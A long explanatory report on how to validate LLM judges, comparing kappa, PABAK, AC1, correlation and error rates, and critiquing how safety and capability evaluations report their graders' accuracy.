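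Feinstein and Cicchetti identified a second paradox, in which kappa can be higher when two raters use the labels at less similar rates. Suppose a Judge C also matches the graders on 475 of the 500 outputs, but misses 12 harmful ones and flags 13 harmless ones. Its errors nearly cancel, so it flags 10.2% of outputs, close to the true failure rate of 10%, while Judge B flags 14.2%. Judge C's kappa is 0.72, lower than Judge B's 0.77, because Judge B's more frequent flagging lowers the agreement expected by chance, which raises its kappa.

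### What PABAK and AC1 assume

Statisticians have proposed other coefficients that avoid low values when one label is rare. Byrt and colleagues (1993) suggested the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. For two labels, it is:

PABAK = 2 × p_o − 1

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is kappa with chance agreement fixed at 50%, as if both raters used both labels equally often. It is therefore percent agreement on a different scale. It avoids the paradox of low kappa despite high agreement, but a judge that passes everything can still score high when most items should pass.

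Gwet (2008) proposed a coefficient called AC1. *Measuring agreement among several raters* summarizes Gwet's objection to kappa, which is that its chance term uses all the ratings, although most ratings are not guesses. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For two labels, it is:

p_e = 2q(1 − q)

Here q is the share of items flagged, averaged over the two raters. The formula assumes that raters guess only on some items, that a guess is equally likely to be either label, and that guessing is rare when almost all items receive the same label. When q is close to zero, so is the chance term, and AC1 is close to percent agreement.

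The last assumption may be reasonable for two careful doctors, but it is risky for an LLM judge. If a judge passes nearly everything, AC1 is high whether nearly everything is acceptable or the judge cannot recognize a failure.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Passes all 500 outputs | 102 of 105 case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 95.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 97.1% |
| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
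| AC1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

PABAK and AC1 are higher for the judge that caught none of the inaccurate explanations than for Judge B, which caught 96% of the harmful outputs.

Published data show similar contrasts. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, some pairs of raters had a kappa of 0 but an AC1 between 0.858 and 0.890. The paper treats AC1's stability as an advantage. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a scenario in which the raters never agree on one of the two labels, and kappa is negative while AC1 is very close to the observed agreement. If that label is "harmful", the negative kappa is the more useful warning.

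A kappa near zero doesn't prove that the raters are bad, however. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) had two human auditors check 690 test questions for 12 possible defects. The auditors agreed 99.1% of the time on whether the wrong answers offered to the model were really wrong. AC1 was 0.991, but kappa was 0 because they had found almost nothing to flag. They agreed only 77.0% of the time on whether each question had a single clear answer. Kappa was again close to zero, but AC1 was 0.743, which readers could easily mistake for decent agreement about which questions were ambiguous. The paper reports all three statistics, so readers can tell the two cases apart.

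### High agreement with different scores

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of these statistics on LLM judges. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and a range of LLM judges marked each answer correct or incorrect. Thakur and colleagues chose an easy task so that human disagreement would not confuse the results. Individual human markers agreed with the human majority 98.5% of the time.

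Percent agreement was high for nearly all the judges and did little to distinguish them. The researchers used kappa in an earlier version of the paper but switched to Scott's pi, which is similar but calculates chance agreement from the two raters' combined label frequencies. They dropped kappa because its chance term adjusts for differences in how often the raters use each label, and those differences are part of what a validation should measure.

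The choice between pi and kappa matters little for good judges. Judge A scores 0.68 on both, and Judge B scores 0.76 on pi and 0.77 on kappa. The paper's formula for pi uses kappa's chance term, so readers cannot be sure which of the two the researchers calculated.

Scott's pi separated the judges much better than percent agreement did. Llama-3 8B, for example, agreed with people well over 80% of the time but had a pi of only 0.59. This judge scored all nine models 6 to 26 percentage points higher than people did.

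There is a simple limit to how far scores can differ. If a judge and a human label the same answers, the gap between their scores is the difference between the two kinds of error:

judge's score − human score = (wrong answers passed − correct answers failed) / all answers

The gap between the judge's score and the human score is zero if the judge's errors cancel, and equals the whole disagreement rate if they all go in the same direction. An agreement of 90% therefore allows a gap of 0 to 10 points. Thakur and colleagues write that judges with more than 90% agreement can be off by more than 10 points, which is impossible if both figures describe the same answers. Their main point still holds, because even a gap of 5 points can be larger than the difference between two models.

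Pi did not solve this problem either. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B had almost the same pi (0.87 and 0.88), but GPT-4 Turbo scored seven of the nine models lower than people did, and Llama-3 70B scored all nine higher. The text of the paper puts the gap for the best judges at up to 5 points, but its table of scores includes a gap of 7.5 points. Human graders gave Llama-2 13B Chat 56.5%, and Llama-3 70B gave it 64%.

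High overall agreement also hid a weakness in judging vague answers. The researchers sorted one model's wrong answers by type of error and checked how many each of the two judges caught. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague. For Llama-3 70B, the figures were 96.6% and 23.3%. Either judge would therefore give too high a score to a model that often gives vague answers.

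Judges with low agreement could still rank models well. Mistral 7B had a pi of only 0.66, but its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking, because it was too generous to all of them. A simple program that looked for the correct answer in the text reached 0.99, although it was too strict. A low agreement statistic is therefore not enough to reject a judge used only to compare models that differ as widely as these did.

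### When agreement statistics are the right choice

Percent agreement and kappa are well suited to testing whether two raters are interchangeable, because they treat both raters alike and do not assume that either is right. Sensitivity and specificity require someone to decide which outputs are failures, and for many preferences, such as which of two travel articles is better, there may be no correct answer.

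Evaluators can also calculate kappa between two human graders, which gives a realistic standard for the judge. If the judge–human and human–human kappas come from the same outputs, they share the same mix of easy and difficult cases and roughly the same base rate. The human–human kappa is therefore a much fairer benchmark for the judge than a fixed threshold. An evaluator who wants to replace one of several human graders has good reason to make this comparison.

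Comparing a judge's agreement with humans to the agreement between humans is less useful when failures are rare. Suppose an LLM judge had replaced one of the auditors in the study by Dutta and colleagues and approved every set of wrong answers. It would have had about 99% agreement and a kappa of 0 with the other auditor, just as the human auditors had with each other. The judge is as good as a person by this standard, but the comparison does not show whether either would notice a defect.

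Agreement is even weaker evidence when both raters are LLMs, because two models can agree by making the same mistakes. A good result for one judge also does not carry over to another. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that MT-Bench and similar studies do not directly establish that smaller models, which researchers can run on their own computers, are equally reliable judges.

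The argument that kappa doesn't require treating either rater as correct also has limited force in most safety and capability evaluations, because a developer that publishes a failure rate is making a claim about the outputs, not about how well two raters agree. Human graders may disagree about some of the reference labels, but once the evaluators have chosen those labels, they can calculate sensitivity and specificity from the same data as kappa.

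Sometimes readers can do this themselves. If a paper gives percent agreement, kappa and the base rate, they can work out p_e from the kappa formula and then the share of outputs that the judge flagged:

share flagged = (1 − base rate − p_e) / (1 − 2 × base rate)

Judge A labels (1 − 0.10 − 0.844) / 0.80, or 0.07, of the outputs positive. This rate, the base rate, the percent agreement and the number of outputs together determine all four cells of the confusion matrix. The method fails only when the base rate is exactly 50%, though rounding can make the result imprecise.

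If a paper reports percent agreement and kappa but not the base rate, readers may be unable to tell whether the judge misses inaccurate explanations or flags accurate ones. On the 45 harder responses, Zhang and Coston's judge and author agreed about the accuracy of the explanation in 43 cases, with a kappa of 0.646. Two sets of counts fit these figures. In one, the author found four inaccurate explanations and the judge flagged two of them, a sensitivity of 50%. In the other, the author found two and the judge flagged both, a sensitivity of 100%, but the judge also flagged two accurate explanations.

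## Correlation with human scores and rankings

Researchers use correlation to validate judges that give scores and to test whether a judge ranks models the way people do. However, correlation is unaffected by a constant difference between the judge's scores and human scores. A judge can also rank models almost perfectly while mislabeling many of their outputs.

### Three coefficients and two levels

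Papers on LLM judges mostly use three coefficients, each of which runs from −1 to 1:

- **Pearson's r** measures how close the judge's scores and the human scores come to a straight-line relationship.
- **Spearman's ρ** is Pearson's r calculated on ranks, so only the order of the scores matters.
- **Kendall's τ** is the share of pairs that both raters put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

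Kendall's τ is the easiest to interpret. Without ties, a τ of 0.80 means that the raters order 90% of pairs the same way and 10% differently.

Researchers can calculate the correlation between judge and human scores over single outputs or over models. At the output level, each data point is one output with a judge score and a human score. At the leaderboard level, each data point is a model with an average score or win rate from the judge and another from humans. The two levels can have very different numbers of data points. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports them separately, and its human check covers 180 outputs but only nine models. When a paper gives a "correlation with humans" without naming the level, readers cannot tell whether it supports a claim about scoring single outputs or about comparing models.

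### A judge that scores two points too high

Suppose a person and an LLM judge grade five outputs from 1 to 10, and an output needs a 7 to pass.

| Output | Human score | Judge score | Human verdict | Judge verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | Fail | Fail |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | Fail | Fail |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | Fail | Pass |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | Fail | Pass |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | Pass | Pass |

The judge scores every output exactly two points higher than the person does, so all three correlations are 1. But the judge passes 60% of the outputs, while the person passes only 20%, and the judge misses two of the four failures. Subtracting two points from each of the judge's scores would correct every verdict, but readers can only do this if the paper reports the offset.

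Real LLM judges also show average offsets in their scores, which correlation does not measure. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* compared two small judges with human raters. Their Pearson correlations with the human scores were 0.275 and 0.340, with widely overlapping confidence intervals, but one judge scored outputs 23.04 points too high on average and the other 9.54 points too high. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) compared LLM judges with each other. The pair with the highest correlation (0.895) also had the largest average difference (0.122), while another pair had a correlation of 0.820 and almost no average difference (0.004).

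A high correlation also doesn't mean that a judge and a human agree on the size of an improvement. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater scored 20 pairs of programs before and after an LLM had cleaned up the code. Their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.77, and both almost always preferred the cleaned-up version, but the judge's scores showed an improvement 2.8 times as large as the human's. With only one human rater, it is unclear which was more accurate.

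Some papers also report a p-value, which adds little. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports correlations of 0.884 and 0.861 on 100 outputs and treats the tiny p-values as evidence that the judge is reliable. These p-values only test whether the correlation is zero, and with 100 outputs even a correlation of 0.20 would be statistically significant. The average scores in the same table are better evidence, because the judge's were within 0.05 points of the human ones.

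The correlation also depends on who the human raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

### How averaging hides wrong labels

A leaderboard averages over many outputs, so a judge's errors on single outputs may barely affect the order of the models. Suppose a judge catches 60% of failures and passes 70% of acceptable outputs, whichever model wrote them. If a model fails on 10 of 100 outputs, the judge should flag about 6 of the 10 failures and 27 of the 90 acceptable outputs, or 33 in total. These are the expected results for five models:

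| True failure rate | Judged failure rate | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 69% |
| 20% | 36% | 68% |
| 30% | 39% | 67% |
| 40% | 42% | 66% |
| 50% | 45% | 65% |

The judge gets about a third of the labels wrong, but it ranks the models perfectly and all three correlations are 1. Sampling error could still swap neighboring models in a small sample, but almost never would with 10,000 outputs per model. But the judge's failure rates are still badly wrong. The best model's rate is more than three times its true value, and the gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 40 percentage points to 12.

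A judge that makes errors can still rank models correctly, but only if it makes the same errors on every model. If it favors the style of one developer's models, grading more outputs will not correct the ranking.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested how well averaging works. Five LLM judges compared answers from nine models in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, each with a human vote. Agreement with the human vote on single contests was low, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30, partly because one person's vote is a noisy reference label. Agreement with the human ranking varied much more between judges. The two best judges each had a τ of 0.89, meaning each put two of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order. The worst had a τ of 0.17, with 15 pairs in the wrong order.

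Han and Kim predicted before the study that the median τ would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67. They also looked at 23 pairs of models in which people clearly preferred one model. Three of the judges could not reliably identify the preferred model in 6, 8 and 16 of these pairs respectively, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Averaging removed much of the random error but not the judges' systematic preferences.

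### AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena

Leaderboard correlation became a common way to validate automated benchmarks in 2023 and 2024. An early example is *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which used LLM judges to simulate human preferences. The judges agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs of answers, about as often as another person did (66%). Over 11 systems, the Spearman correlation between the judges' ranking and the human one was 0.98. But the judges' win rates were often wrong, and the size and direction of the error varied by system. The judges gave GPT-4 a win rate of 79.0%, compared with 69.8% from people, and gave an older model, Davinci001, 24.4%, compared with 32.5% from people.

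AlpacaEval, a related benchmark, has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its documentation lists how well different judges did at both levels:

| Judge | Agreement with people on single pairs | Spearman correlation over nine models |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge | 69.2% | 0.97 |
| An earlier GPT-4 judge | 65.3% | 0.98 |
| A rule that always picks the longer answer | 62.2% | 0.27 |
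| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 0.72 |

The length rule agreed with people more often than ChatGPT did but ranked the models far less accurately, so good performance on one measure doesn't guarantee good performance on the other. The documentation also warns that a correlation over nine models is "not very reliable". With that sample size, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.98.

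The original AlpacaEval ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena, but developers could easily manipulate it. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it for detailed answers instead of concise ones. After they adjusted for length, the same change in prompt raised the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the correlation to 0.98 over 38 models, although this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

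*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. Its headline correlation of 98.6% with the Chatbot Arena ranking applies after adjusting both rankings for style, such as answer length and formatting. Against the ordinary English-language Arena ranking, the Spearman correlation was 93.2% and Kendall's τ was 80.0%, so the two rankings ordered about 19 of the 190 pairs of models differently. The Spearman correlation depended on the judge, ranging from 70.5% with Llama 3 70B to 95.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

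The same benchmarks did worse in *Auto-Arena* (2024), which tested them on a different set of models:

| Benchmark | Source of the figure | Models | Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Dubois and colleagues | 38 | 0.98 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | *Auto-Arena* | 9 | 0.82 |
| Arena-Hard, no style adjustment | Li, Chiang and colleagues | 20 | 0.93 |
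| Arena-Hard, no style adjustment | *Auto-Arena* | 9 | 0.86 |

*Auto-Arena* introduced a competing benchmark and reported a correlation of 0.92 with human rankings in its own test. The test included only nine models, so chance alone could produce differences this large between the benchmarks' correlations.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) also points out that including systems of widely varying quality can inflate a correlation even if the judge cannot separate the best ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with 18 models in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. In one setup, Kendall's τ fell by 25 points when they counted only pairs of models with similar Arena ratings. The restricted test is more relevant to most developers, who usually want to compare a new model with its closest rivals or its own previous version.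 *WildBench* (2024) reports the correlation for the top six models separately for this reason, although six is a very small sample.

### The critique from information retrieval

Search researchers use LLM judges to grade how relevant documents are to a query, then rank search systems by those grades. *UMBRELA* (2024) introduced a widely discussed judge. In one comparison of 75 systems, the judge's ranking and the human ranking had a τ of 0.89. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) removed the 15 weakest systems and found a τ of 0.84, which is still high. But one system scored 0.81 with the judge's labels and only 0.63 with human labels.

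Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that researchers should always report agreement on individual labels alongside ranking correlations. They cite a study of dialogue systems in which the ranking correlation was perfect but agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric. They also object that a ranking check covers only existing systems, whereas evaluations are meant to identify better systems in the future.

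Their own experiment supports this objection. They used the UMBRELA judge both to reorder each system's search results and to score the reordered results. The judge and the human assessors then disagreed about 18% of pairs of systems, more than twice the share for the original systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with the judge but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human assessors. The high correlation over the original systems did not reveal this problem. A similar failure could affect any leaderboard if developers also use its judge to improve their models.

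Measuring agreement on individual labels doesn't show whether the judge or the human is right when they disagree. One of the confusion matrices in *UMBRELA* shows many documents that people gave the highest grade and the judge gave the lowest. When the researchers read some of these documents, the judge sometimes appeared to be right. They could find these cases only because they had compared individual labels.

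### Screening judges by correlation and then by kappa

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior et al., 2025) screened 54 LLM judges in two steps. The judges and three human experts scored 1,994 answers against reference answers. In the first step, 36 judges reached a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The second step compared each judge's kappa with the experts to the experts' kappas with each other, which averaged 0.801. This left 27 judges, of which 23 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed among themselves, and four agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed among themselves.

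Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is not enough, which is correct in principle, but their results are weak evidence for it. The 27 judges that passed the second step also had the 27 highest correlations, so raising the correlation threshold to about 0.825 would have selected the same judges. Their example of a judge with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45 is hypothetical. Large constant offsets were probably rare in this test because the human scale had only three values and the judges had a reference answer.

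The second step was also sensitive to tiny differences. One judge passed with a kappa of 0.753, while another failed with 0.754, because the human benchmark was recalculated for each judge.

### When to report correlation

Correlation works well for choosing between models, because adding the same amount to every model's score does not change their order. It also suits graded qualities with no natural pass mark, such as the clarity of an essay.

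Evaluators who want to rank models should measure the correlation between the judge's ranking and the human ranking, and report how many models it covers and how it changes when only the models closest in performance are compared. Gao and colleagues found that the judges best at picking the better of two answers were not always the best at ranking models, even on the same data.

For graded scores, three additions make up for most of what correlation leaves out:

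- **The mean signed error**, which is the average of the judge's score minus the human score. It shows whether the judge is too generous or too harsh.
- **The mean absolute error**, which reveals errors that cancel out in the signed error.
- **A plot or table of judge scores against human scores**, which shows where on the scale the errors occur.

Mean absolute error and mean signed error are most useful together. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the more generous judge had a mean absolute error of 27.71 and a mean signed error of +23.04, so most of its error was in one direction. The other judge's figures were 18.64 and +9.54. Subtracting a constant from the scores would therefore help the first judge more than the second.

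Evaluators should also calculate the signed error separately for each model, since an error that differs between models can change the ranking. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that its judge scored GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did, and Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference between these errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that doesn't rule out a real bias.

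Offsets can also vary with the score. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, the human rater gave higher scores than the judge, especially to the outputs that the judge rated lowest. No single correction would fix this, but a table of judge scores against human scores shows it. If the evaluation has a pass mark, readers can also derive the confusion matrix from that table by grouping the scores into passes and failures.

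## What safety and capability evaluations publish about their graders

Safety and capability evaluations report many different figures about their judges. Some give an average scoring error, which can look acceptable even if a judge gives every output the same score. Others report error rates but divide the errors by the wrong total. Developers' model reports are harder to assess because a developer may spread its results over several documents and keep some details private.

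### HarmBench and the average scoring error

HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether models comply with harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and harassment. It includes human labels, which other researchers can use to check judges. Dev and colleagues did this with 596 responses from 24 models. Three people had graded each response 0 or 1, with 0 for a refusal. Dev and colleagues added up the three grades and treated the total, from 0 to 3, as the correct score. They interpret a total of 1 or 2 as partial compliance, although it could also mean that the graders disagreed.

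Five LLMs then graded the responses. The published figure for each judge is its mean absolute error as a share of the scale (normalized mean absolute error). GPT-4.1 had the lowest error, at 0.098 (95% confidence interval 0.081 to 0.115), or about 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

Very different judges could have this error. One might give the opposite extreme score to 10% of the responses and match people exactly on the rest. Another might be one point off on 29% of the responses. The first judge would be much worse for a safety test if all its errors came from scoring harmful responses as refusals.

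Dev and colleagues also chart each judge's average bias to show the direction of its errors. Among other benchmarks of harmful output from 2024, StrongREJECT reports both bias and absolute error, and JailbreakBench reports false positive and false negative rates.

### One judge, four sets of instructions

Dev and colleagues also tested how much the wording of the judge's instructions matters. They compared HarmBench's own grading instructions with three more elaborate versions. One split the grading into separate criteria, one had an LLM rewrite the instructions, and one used software to tune them on artificial examples. These are the errors on HarmBench:

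| Judge | Original instructions | Separate criteria | Rewritten by an LLM | Tuned by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.524 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.436 | 0.116 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.437 | 0.153 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.437 | 0.149 |

The simplest instructions worked best for every judge. GPT-4.1 went from the lowest error in the table to one of the highest when only its instructions changed. A paper that cites earlier validation of GPT-4.1 therefore gives readers little assurance unless it also used the earlier work's instructions.

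Four of the five judges had an error of 0.436 or 0.437 with the rewritten instructions. Different models rarely make such similar errors by chance. The most likely explanation is that the rewritten instructions led all four to give nearly every response the same score. If they scored everything as a refusal, their error would equal the share of human grades that were 1, and their sensitivity would be about zero. If they scored everything as harmful, their error would equal the share that were 0, and their specificity would be about zero. The average error would be about 44% in either case.

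HarmBench's three grades per response would also allow a comparison with human agreement, but Dev and colleagues did not make one for this dataset. They recruited nonexpert graders only for the essays and one of the biology sets, so readers have no human standard for judging whether 0.098 is good.

### Biology answers and the work of AI agents

Two of the four datasets in the RAND study test what AI models know or can do in biology. The fourth consists of school essays.

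| Dataset | Graded material | Items | Reference score | GPT-4.1's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTAQ | A model's written answers about laboratory techniques | 48 | Average of three biologists with doctoral-level training | 0.120 |
| TwistDNA | Records of AI agents trying to order DNA | 70 | One of three such biologists | 0.038 |
| PERSUADE | Essays by school students | 235 | Combined score of two or three experts | 0.134 |
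| HarmBench | Responses to harmful requests | 596 | Sum of three people's grades | 0.098 |

The errors in the table are for the original instructions. GPT-4.1 looks best on TwistDNA, but its low error there doesn't show that it judges agents better than essays, because the error depends on how widely the correct scores vary. If most attempts deserve similar scores, a judge can get a low error by giving a typical score every time.

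On TwistDNA, four different models given the software-tuned instructions each had an error of 0.188. Their significance test results were also identical to four decimal places, which is very unlikely unless the models gave the same scores. They may well have given one score to all 70 attempts, in which case they could not distinguish a success from a failure. Yet their error was almost the same as the 0.187 of BioTAQ's nonexpert human graders. Normalization puts different scales into the same units, but it doesn't make errors comparable between datasets.

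The reference scores also limit what these checks can show. Only one biologist graded each TwistDNA attempt, so the data cannot show how often experts would disagree. Three experts graded each BioTAQ answer, but there are only 48 answers, all from the older model Mistral-7B. A judge that grades those answers well might still miss the subtler mistakes of a stronger model.

Small samples also make comparisons between LLM and human graders less reliable. In a simple comparison on BioTAQ, GPT-4.1's error was a statistically significant 5.3 percentage points lower than the nonexperts'. After Dev and colleagues controlled for differences between individual graders, the gap was 1.5 points and no longer significant. They also warn that their datasets may be too easy to show further improvement, because some of the remaining error may come from wrong labels or ambiguous questions.

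### Two error rates with the wrong denominator

A paper can report a "false positive rate" and a "false negative rate" and still mislead readers about how often its judge errs. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on harmful requests in English and Hausa, a West African language. It used 60 requests in two languages and four phrasings, which gave 480 prompts per model and 1,440 responses in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each response safe or unsafe.

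Two experts labeled a random sample of 270 responses. The published figures are:

| Statistic | Published value |
|---|---|
| Agreement between judge and human labels | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Precision of "unsafe" verdicts | 94.4% |
| "False positive rate" | 3.7% |
| "False negative rate" | 9.6% |
| Cohen's kappa, described as agreement between the experts | 0.692 |

The two error rates, 3.7% and 9.6%, cannot be class-conditional. If they were, the overall error rate would be a weighted average of the two and would lie between them. But the judge disagreed with the human labels on 36 of the 270 responses, or 13.3%, which is higher than both.

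The figures fit if Said and Sani divided both kinds of error by all 270 responses. Ten false positives are 3.7% of 270, and 26 false negatives are 9.6%. Together they make up the 36 disagreements. Said and Sani also report "26 discrepancies" in which the judge missed harm that the human annotators noticed.

The precision then gives the rest of the table. If 94.4% of the "unsafe" verdicts were right and ten were wrong, there were between 167 and 170 true positives, a range that exists only because the published precision is rounded.

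| | Reference: unsafe | Reference: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 167–170 | 10 |
| Judge: safe | 26 | 64–67 |

The human labels therefore put 193 to 196 responses in the unsafe class and 74 to 77 in the safe class. These are the error rates with the correct denominators:

| | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 3.7% | 13.0% to 13.5% |
| False negative rate | 9.6% | 13.3% to 13.5% |

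According to the corrected rates, the judge flagged about one in eight safe responses and missed between one in seven and one in eight unsafe ones. Said and Sani instead conclude that it is "rarely too strict" and misses one in ten violations. The judge made more false negatives than false positives only because the sample contained far more unsafe responses. With 270 labels, the rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 19% for the false negative rate and about 7% to 23% for the false positive rate.

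Readers can quickly spot this mistake in other papers by checking whether the two error rates add up to the overall disagreement, as 3.7% and 9.6% add up to 13.3%. If they do, both rates are probably shares of the whole sample. Reporting errors as shares of all items, as *Beyond Case Law* does, is fine if they are labeled that way.

### What the corrected rates change

Said and Sani argue that their attack success rates, which are judged failure rates, are conservative lower bounds because the judge's false negatives outnumbered its false positives. This holds for the sample as a whole, where the judge flagged 16 fewer responses than the human labelers did, a gap of 5.9 percentage points. The judged failure rate for all 1,440 responses was 64.8%, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher.

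But the argument does not hold for every condition in the study. When both error rates are about 13%, false positives outnumber false negatives if fewer than about half of the responses are unsafe. The judge flagged only 42.8% of responses to one of the four phrasings, and 23.3% of Claude's answers to the Hausa version of that phrasing. If its error rates there were the same as in the whole sample, these figures are too high rather than too low. Readers cannot check whether they were, because the published summary pools all the models, languages and phrasings.

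The judge's kappa with the human labels, calculated from the rebuilt table, is 0.69. If there were exactly 167 true positives, it is 0.692, the same figure that Said and Sani report for agreement between the two experts. This could be a coincidence, or they may have reported the judge's kappa as the experts' by mistake. If so, the paper contains no measure of how often the experts agreed with each other. The validation section also doesn't explain how the two experts' labels became a single reference label.

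Said and Sani cite the judge's own confidence, which averaged 0.99, as further evidence of its stability. But the judge disagreed with the human labels on 13.3% of the sample, so its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

### A second LLM as a check

Because Gemini 2.5 Flash was judging another Gemini model, Said and Sani also had GPT-4o grade 150 of the responses. Both judges rated 40.0% of Claude's responses safe. For Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26.0% safe and GPT-4o rated 18.0% safe. Said and Sani call this difference a "kinship bias" and conclude that Gemini 3 Pro's true failure rate is probably higher than the one they published.

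The evidence for this is thin. The percentages fit a sample of 50 responses per model, which would mean that one judge passed 13 of Gemini's responses and the other passed 9. Even if the judges disagreed on only four responses, the difference would not be statistically significant (p = 0.125). The difference could also mean that GPT-4o was too harsh. The human labels would be a better test, because a random sample of 270 should contain roughly 90 responses from each model. If the judge favored its own family, its false negative rate would be higher for Gemini 3 Pro than for the other two models.

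### Three model reports from spring 2025

Model reports cover many more evaluations than a typical paper, so each evaluation gets less space. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined how much three developers disclosed about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time.

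They compared the reports with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard with 28 criteria, including whether a report says if anyone compared an LLM judge with people or other judges. For most tests, two analysts independently rated each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three authors then discussed the ratings and sent them to the companies for comment. The authors had also helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that others might rate the reports differently.

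Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests that people grade and those for tests that a model grades. Counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23. Taking the best example of each from any of the three reports, the developers at least partially satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria and fully satisfied eight. They satisfied far fewer for any single test:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
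|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

These totals are weak evidence about judges in particular. A developer could score well by describing the questions and the model's results without giving any evidence that the judge was accurate. Several of the tests were multiple-choice, so they needed no judge. Reed and colleagues emphasize three gaps, none of which concerns judges: no report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers prompted the model, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

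The o3 report's results on the Virology Capabilities Test show how much the scoring method can matter. The report used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When the test's creators later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably stopped distinguishing between the models. No judge was at fault, since even a perfect grader would have reported a tie.

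The comparison covers only one kind of risk and three reports that are more than a year old. It also measures what developers disclosed rather than what they did, so they may have checked a judge without reporting it. Reed and colleagues write that model reports seem to have become more detailed over time.

### Known biases in OpenAI's health scores

In its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for answer length. This corrects a known weakness in the grading, which is that graders score each answer against a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. Answers of 2,000 characters keep their score, longer ones lose points and shorter ones gain them. On the main version of the benchmark, the adjustment is 2.99 points for every 500 characters above or below that length.

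| Model | Unadjusted score | Average length in characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 |

The length penalty moves GPT-6 Astra from third place to first. OpenAI publishes the scores with and without it, the answer lengths and the size of the penalty, so readers can repeat the calculation. They may disagree with the adjustment because, as OpenAI acknowledges, some longer answers are better because they contain more useful information.

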